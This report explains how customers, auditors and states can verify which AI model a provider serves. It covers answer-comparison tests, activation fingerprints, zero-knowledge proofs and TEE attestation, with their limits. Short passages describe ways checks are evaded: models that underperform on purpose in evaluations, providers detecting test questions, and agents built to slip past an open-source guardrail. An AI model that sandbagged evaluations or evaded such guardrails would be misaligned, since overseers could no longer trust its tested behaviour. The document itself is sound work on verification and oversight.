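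The first fault was in routing. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

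Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request reached the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, and some users were affected more than others. Keeping a session on one attested replica could have the same effect. Attestation could have revealed the error only if the evidence included the context setting and the customer's policy ruled out the long-context servers. Both kinds of server were Anthropic's own, so a policy that accepted any approved build would have accepted both.

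The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The fault lasted until August 28 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4. As with Grok's July 2025 update, attestation would probably have passed the change because the company made it itself.

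The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. Claude's software chose each token from the most probable candidates, which it found with a fast approximate method. A bug in Google's XLA compiler for TPUs sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August after rewriting the code to fix a related precision problem, and the bug began to affect Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models.

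The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so whether one customer's answer went wrong could depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and hashes of the weights and the approved program would have matched both times.

Anthropic's engineers struggled to find the faults, partly because each one produced different symptoms on different hardware and privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations. A receipt that identified the server's configuration could have helped them group complaints by type of server without reading the conversations. Anthropic's benchmarks had also missed the decline, so it developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

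## Can the model be identified from its answers alone?

Most AI services offer no attestation evidence, so outsiders can check the model only through its answers. One answer is weak evidence because a model can respond to the same prompt in many ways and two models can give the same response, but a large set of answers is much stronger.

### Comparing two sets of answers

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run them on a trusted machine and send the same prompts to that machine and to the service. The auditor computes a distance between the two sets of answers, then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to AI services with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

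MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here P is the reference model, with p and p′ as two of its answers, and Q is the service, with q and q′ as two of its answers. E means the average over many pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. The distance is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

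For k, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the prompt asks for three colors:

| Reference weights | Service |
|---|---|
| red green blue | blue green red |
| red green gold | blue white red |
| red white blue | blue green gold |

The three pairs of reference answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The service's answers have the same average. The nine mixed pairs have six matches in total, an average of 2/3. The distance is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

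To see whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor divides the six answers into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The original division gives a distance of 2 and the next highest is 0.89, so a random division would produce a distance this large one time in ten, a p-value of 10%. Auditors usually require 5% or less, which is impossible with three answers per side. With ten answers per side there are 92,378 possible divisions, enough to allow much smaller p-values.

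### The first audits

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured this power with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of five models that were quantized or added a hidden watermark to their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were not.

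"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit, carried out in the summer of 2024, of 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. The audit accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and 11 endpoints still gave a different distribution of answers. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The answers from its version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed, but the paper states that none of the audited companies saw the work before publication.

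A failed test doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake with the sampling settings.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such methods detect smaller changes. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Models asked to identify themselves could name their family and developer, but not reliably their size or precision.

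The MMD test detected 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' median also included watermarked and 4-bit versions, which may have been easier to detect. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found that these are a much stronger signal than text, but the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison. In their March 2025 survey, four of the eleven providers returned no log probabilities.

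### Audits in 2026

Closed models can be audited in one situation, when a reseller claims to pass on a model that its developer also sells directly. The official API then supplies the reference answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of these resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. Two advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

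To estimate the error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If LLMmap's false-alarm rate was similar in the real audit, false alarms would explain at most one or two of the eleven failures.

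Identification results and benchmark scores didn't always agree. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. That benchmark alone probably wouldn't have exposed the swap. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's API, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

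*KBF* (2026) also uses the official API as its reference, but its questions are near the limits of a model's knowledge. The auditor keeps questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls.

Precision is harder to judge. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared providers that declared different precisions for the same model, using eight answers at a time. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random altered sample as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00 between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a large Qwen model, but 0.67 between 8-bit and 4-bit versions of DeepSeek V3.2. Because the endpoints belonged to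 different providers, differences other than precision may have helped the test.

Honest providers also differ in their temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token), default system prompts and penalties for repetition. A test calibrated on one setup can mistake these for a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two by scoring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

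z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and an answer's surprise is the sum over its tokens. If an answer has a surprise of 150, and the model's own answers would average 120 with a standard deviation of 8, its z-score is 3.75. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that number with the highest that legitimate setups normally produce.

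*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When about 20 of 200 requests went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD test, compared under the same calibration in two settings, had no power in either. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, though, and counts 8-bit versions as honest. In one setting, it never detected an older release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

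### Why identical weights can give different text

An auditor could try to identify a model by comparing the service's answers with local ones at temperature zero, but when Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. The same weights and prompt should have given the same text, because at temperature zero a model always picks the token with the highest score.

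The main reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

The size of the batch a server processes a request in affects how the chip divides up its sums, which can change how the results are rounded. Batch size varies with the server's load, so the same request can be processed in batches of different sizes. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from different text. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this variation in batch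 size as the primary reason nearly all AI services give varying results.

Thinking Machines researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. The change made the server somewhat slower.

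*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often changing only the batch size alters a token. The rate was 0.48% for Llama 3.1 8B on math problems. If tokens changed independently at that rate, a 500-token answer would be unchanged about 9% of the time.

Some inference software, including SGLang, now offers a deterministic mode (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). If a provider used it, an auditor with the same weights, software and type of chip could check whether the answers match exactly. Most services use a mixture of hardware and software, so a practical test has to tolerate some rounding noise.

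### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can make verification easier by recording some of the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn these into a compact fingerprint, which a provider could send with each answer or attach to an inference receipt. It works as follows:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones.
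2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The polynomial saves space because it makes the positions unnecessary. For example, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), so the numbers 2 and 1 are enough to recover the value at either position.
3. The verifier runs the full text through its own copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once.
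4. The verifier compares its activations with the fingerprint. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

In tests across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, compared with at least 125 for other models and at least 67 for prompts with hidden additions, such as an instruction to praise tacos. There were no false alarms or missed changes. Creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

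Ong and colleagues warn that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit inference is small, and slight fine-tuning or minor prompt edits are much harder to detect. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of words. Many inference programs pick each token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should make almost the same choices. The verifier scores each token by

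difference = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the verifier's totals are 4.30 for "blue", 4.25 for "gray" and 1.90 for "green". The verifier subtracts the total for the word the provider wrote from the highest total. The difference is 0 for "blue" and 0.05 for "gray", which rounding could explain. For "green" it is 2.40, which would be suspicious if it happened often. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens.

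In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits. When the provider and the verifier had different GPUs, the average difference could not reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models, even with 10,000 tokens.

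A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider beyond sharing the seed. With either method, the verifier can reduce its work by checking a random sample of answers.

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so Token-DiFR doesn't need a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. Their results therefore showed a different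 serving configuration, which doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

All the methods that examine activations or individual tokens require the verifier to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving cryptographically that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping some of the inputs secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that applying those weights to the customer's prompt produced the answer. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer separately, and the customer checks the commitment against the one announced for the model.

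A provider that ran even slightly different weights could not in practice produce a valid proof, and the proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware or statistics. But it covers only the calculation it describes, so that calculation has to include any system prompt. Someone also has to vouch for the commitment, as with a reference value.

The main obstacle is how long proofs take to create. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a leading system, on Llama 2 7B. Creating a proof took 388 seconds, while checking it took 2.4 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take more than 18 days.

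Newer systems are faster, but their results are hard to compare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. It is designed to prove how someone trained a model, and the time covers only part of the calculation, so it doesn't show how long proving a chatbot's answer would take. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another system took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. All these tests used models far smaller than today's largest, which have a trillion parameters or more.

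*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes less computation than proving the full calculation. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation in a hash tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer checks one path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 MB and takes 12 milliseconds to verify. However, it reveals the weights along that path and is weaker evidence than a proof of the full calculation.

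### Comparison with attestation

| Method | What the provider must supply | What the verifier needs | Small changes it can miss | Does it work for closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (MMD) | Answers | Reference answers from the weights or a trusted API | 8-bit versions; substitution of a small share of answers | Only with an official API as the reference |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers | The weights | 8-bit versions; some closely related releases | No |
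| LLMmap and *KBF* | Answers to chosen questions | Answers from the official API | Changes that leave those answers the same | Yes, for checking resellers |
| Token-DiFR | Answers, with a shared seed above temperature zero | The weights and the sampling method | Slight temperature changes on mixed hardware | Only for someone who has the weights |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Activation fingerprints | The weights | Slight fine-tuning, minor prompt edits, how the model's words were chosen | Only for someone who has the weights |
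| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof for each answer | A trusted commitment to the weights | Anything outside the proved calculation | Yes, but too slow for large models |
| Attestation that covers the weights | Signed evidence from a TEE | Reference values | Changes after the measurement; faults in approved software | Yes, if the provider publishes a hash |

Attestation is the only method in the table that can identify exact weights with practical overhead. In Cai and colleagues' test of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, running inside a TEE reduced throughput by 15% for a single request and by 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. Attestation requires the provider to adopt the hardware. Anyone with an account can compare answers, but the results are only statistical, like those of the learned models that monitor a device's behavior.

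Testing answers can also catch faults that attestation would miss, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a related fault by having the sampler pick 1% of tokens at random from the model's top candidates, regardless of their scores. Token-DiFR detected this in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest number of tokens. A company with closed weights could run the same check on its own servers.

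Outsiders can't identify a closed model from its answers alone. They can expose a dishonest reseller by comparing its answers with those of the official API, but they have no independent reference for checking the official API. They can compare the official API's answers with those it gave a month earlier, a use that Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the advertised model was running on either date.

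## Who still has to be trusted?

Attestation can identify exact weights, but only if the evidence has not been falsified. In a device network, the owner usually chooses the devices, runs the verifier and decides which firmware to accept. The suspected attacker is an outsider who may have corrupted a device but does not control the verifier or its reference values. By contrast, an AI provider may own the machine, write the serving software and publish the reference values. A provider that also runs the verifier, as Google does for Private AI Compute, is checking itself.

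Attestation moves some of the provider's power to chip makers, verification services and the people who read published code. How much this helps depends on who is checking whom:

| Pair | Who could deceive whom | What the evidence rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and provider | The provider could serve a cheaper model or keep prompts it promised to delete | Chip makers' keys, a verification service, published serving software | The provider writes the software and often the reference values |
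| Model owner and host | The host could copy the weights; the owner could hide a leak for users' data in its software | Chip makers' keys, software that both sides have reviewed | The host has the machine in its building |
| Regulator and laboratory | The laboratory could submit one model and deploy another, or train on the test questions | Chip makers' keys, a record of the tested model, evidence from the deployed servers | The laboratory may also own the cloud or the verification service |
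| Two states | Either could tamper with declared machines or hide others; a state with a chip industry could order false certificates | Keys from chip makers that both states trust, control of physical access | Each state can give orders to the companies on its territory |

### Chip makers' keys

All four pairs depend on the companies that make the processors. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a verifier has to assume that AMD's chips contain no backdoor, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its online service issues genuine certificates. The customer no longer has to trust the many parties who run a cloud, but has to trust AMD a great deal. If the server has an NVIDIA GPU, the customer also has to trust NVIDIA.

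*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, OpenMined and other organizations, gives two reasons why closed firmware is less dangerous than it sounds. Every customer of a chip gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to single out one victim. The key that signs the evidence also depends on the firmware version, so a machine can't pass off one version as another.

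Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from server processors. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both place attacks requiring physical access outside their products' threat models. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, and Intel left its earlier position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

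Whether the exclusion matters depends on whom the customer suspects. The company that houses a server usually also runs its hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes that this company won't attack the chip but treats its software as untrusted, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes the same distinction. This is reasonable if the customer is worried about a rogue administrator at a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but much less so if the worry is the company itself or an unknown reseller with a server at home.

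After researchers produced fake evidence with a genuine key, Intel updated its revocation lists, the lists of keys that verifiers should reject. A verifier with an old copy would still accept the fake evidence, and a stolen key can't be listed until someone notices the theft.

### Customer and provider

*CertClaim* (2026), a method for auditing coding-agent services, assumes that the provider controls the weights, sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical format. It also assumes that the provider may substitute another model in only some sessions and may adapt to the auditor. For example, a provider that recognized the test questions could answer them with the real model and answer other users' questions with a cheap one.

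Attestation makes it harder for a cloud provider to misrepresent which model is running, because the evidence comes from the hardware and not from the model's answers. Trask and colleagues argue that a provider could defeat it only by colluding with the chip maker. This is reassuring when the two are separate companies with little to gain from a joint fraud. But Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. A provider that does so could defeat attestation without another company's help. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, say that users of their prototype must trust Amazon as the maker of the trusted execution environment, and Amazon also owns the cloud it runs in.

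A verification service could also give a false answer. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that doesn't require trust in the infrastructure provider but relies on Intel's service to check evidence correctly and issue authentic tokens. A relying party that sees only the token can't tell whether the service made a mistake. Customers who check the signatures themselves avoid this dependence, but they still need the chip maker's certificates and a current revocation list.

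### Model owner and host: Anthropic's view

*Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for running models in TEEs. It considers three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. The paper also assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

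The model's owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, and the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret. The service provider wants to assure them that it can't read any of this. The paper lists the user's ability to verify the software as optional. Without it, users have to trust the owner as well as the service provider, and the owner may be the party they suspect in a dispute over which model answered.

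The program inside the TEE is a loader that receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise making it work with many models and keeping the owner's secrets out of it, which lets everyone inspect the code without learning anything about the model. But the loader's measurement would then be the same whichever model it loaded, and the paper's requirements for the user don't include a hash of the weights.

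All parties need access to the loader's source code and assurance that the running program matches it. An owner who builds the program alone could add a way to read users' data, and a service provider who builds it alone could add a way to copy the weights. The parties can solve this with a reproducible build, tools that compare the finished program with its source, or a program that an outside group has built and checked.

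The paper also compares three places to keep the key that decrypts the weights:

- **The cloud provider's key-management service.** This is the most convenient option, but the provider can technically reach the key. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could also change the access policy and decrypt the weights.
- **A machine that belongs to the model's owner.** The cloud provider loses its access, but the owner has to build a secure key service and check the attestation evidence correctly.
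- **The TEE itself.** The key never leaves protected memory, but this is difficult to engineer because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate flaws in the underlying technology, such as faults in chips, GPUs and cryptography or tampering by a supplier, from mistakes by the system's builders. Builders might leave a debugging mode on or forget to withdraw an old version's access to the key. An attacker could then use the old version to obtain the weights. Outdated firmware poses a similar risk in a device network.

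For the most dangerous models, the paper relies on a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security. The top two require the TEE to protect against physical attacks and the code inside it to be audited. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise, so an owner who wanted to meet those levels would need additional protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner may even want to block its own access to the weights, starting with training.

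### Regulator and laboratory

When a laboratory gives an auditor access to a model before release, the auditor needs to know whether the public will receive the same model, and for how long. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a safety finding can be true of the tested system and still be useless later, because nobody can establish which system that was. Authorities in Europe and the United States took action after reports in late 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had deployed as the fix.

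Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a provider's own labels could be used to verify which model is running. OpenAI's older API returned a field called `system_fingerprint`, which was supposed to identify the configuration behind an answer. From March to May 2026, they sent the same prompt with fixed settings to six model names and collected 69,600 of these values. The number of different values per name ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for GPT-4.1. No value accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any name.

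These differences don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, since different hardware or serving software could also have caused them. But an auditor who recorded one value could not have used it later to recognize the tested system. The provider also reports the field without a hardware signature, and OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated.

Attestation would be stronger evidence, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it doesn't protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, an independent body therefore checks the evidence. That body could be an audit authority or the processor maker's verification service, but not the agency under review.

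The Google DeepMind pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows how hard such independence is to achieve. The procedure that Trask and colleagues designed for it has five steps:

1. One party starts a TEE in a cloud. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both parties request evidence and check the software inside.
3. The laboratory uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each may hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
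4. Both parties review the visible code and approve the run.
5. The TEE runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

The nonprofit AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in a local context. Both used Google's cloud, and the machine in the AILuminate test had an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100.

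The pilot fell short of the full procedure. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini to use only functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much work. Outsiders could read the source of Google's operating system for the TEE but could not reproduce the individual builds. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification path. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

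The result also applies only to the copy inside the TEE, which the parties shut down after the test. It doesn't show that the Gemini API serves the same weights. Schnabl and colleagues' design includes a hash check on the public server that would show whether the weights match.

### Two states

Suppose two states agree to run only certain models in their largest data centers, and each wants evidence that the other is complying. The inspected state controls the building, the machines and the staff. Designs that trust the physical host not to attack the chip therefore trust the state they are meant to check.

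The chip makers are no longer neutral either, because a state could order one on its territory to certify a false key. A state could also order a cloud company to install compromised software, and the Trusted Computing Group says an opaque hash has no real meaning in that case. Both sides would have to read the software behind the hash and agree on what it does.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can rely on the evidence it trusts. This could help two states that distrust each other's chips. But the model would then be in every one of those TEEs, and breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the weights, so each added maker increases the risk of a leak.

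Attestation also covers only machines that produce evidence. A state could give perfect evidence from every declared server while running a forbidden model in a data center it never declared. To rule this out, the other state would need inspectors, intelligence or records of chip sales.

### Why a correct measurement doesn't mean safe

Even if everyone is honest, the evidence shows only which software and weights are present. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because a processor will correctly report the hash of a program that contains a backdoor. NVIDIA likewise excludes malicious system images from its threat model. *Kettle* (2026), a system that attests how a program was built, requires trust in the source repository because attestation can't determine what the code is meant to do.

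The Trusted Computing Group concludes that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Auditors can't audit weights by reading them, so they usually have to test the model's behavior. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. Such a model would have the same hash in the test and in public use, so it would pass every attestation check.

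Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system to check developers' claims that their AI agents use a guardrail, since developers can make this claim falsely. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers and blocks the unsafe ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent. The program passes the agent's work through the guardrail, and the TEE signs a hash of the user's input and the answer together with the program's measurement.

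Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed evidence 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification caught every change. Running in the trusted execution environment made answers and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and signing added another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 per hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

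The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The other 46% would get through with valid proof that the guardrail had run. About 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. A second guardrail, which checks facts with web searches, caught 81% of false statements.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. A dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail, find wording that it fails to catch, and build an agent that uses that wording. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice and still presents a valid proof. The private agent might also exploit a bug in the measured program to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to prompts that can't execute code, and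 having the research community agree on which guardrails are good enough.

The experiment also depended on models outside the TEE. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an API, and the measured program called Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The evidence can show that the program sent a request to the right address, but not which model answered it. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust those services.

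### What laws and official guidance require

As of December 2026, no law, official guidance or laboratory safety framework appears to require technical proof that a deployed model is the same one that was evaluated. Existing rules mostly call for developers to document their models, assess risks and report changes.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general system of checks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Providers can use it to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only the few whose models carry systemic risk.

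The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) asks providers to document a model's name, version and release date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the full text, providers must update this documentation when the model changes, keep old versions for ten years, and protect the documentation from unintended alteration. But a customer can't use it to check which model a server has loaded.

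Under the safety chapter, a provider gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release and keeps it up to date. None of the chapter's ten commitments mentions proof that the deployed weights match the evaluated ones. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the chapter's security measures, which deal with exploits, network intruders, insiders and the protection of unreleased weights. A laboratory could use TEEs for these purposes without giving outsiders any evidence.

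*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also states that the chapter is about models, not AI systems, although signatories recognize that a risk assessment should take account of the surrounding software and computing resources where these are foreseeable. A system prompt or filter can therefore matter to the assessment even though the chapter does not regulate it.

The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Access would let officials test a model directly. If they tested a copy that the laboratory had set up for them, they would still need evidence that the public was getting the same model.

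California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also relies on developers to report their own changes. Ristea and Mavroudis say it requires developers to assess systemic risks, show that development followed safety standards, and disclose and justify any "substantial modification". An attested server could reveal an undisclosed change, but they don't mention any requirement to use one.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The agency's Zero Trust guidance calls for device checks, but it was written for organizations protecting their own networks, not for customers checking an AI provider.

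RAND's AI security guide recommends some of the relevant technology but doesn't require it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists TEEs from AMD, Intel, Amazon and others. It also uses "attestation" more broadly than hardware engineers do, to include assurances about a model's performance or fairness and records of its approved uses. An attestation in this sense could consist entirely of documents, with no signed evidence from the server that runs the model.
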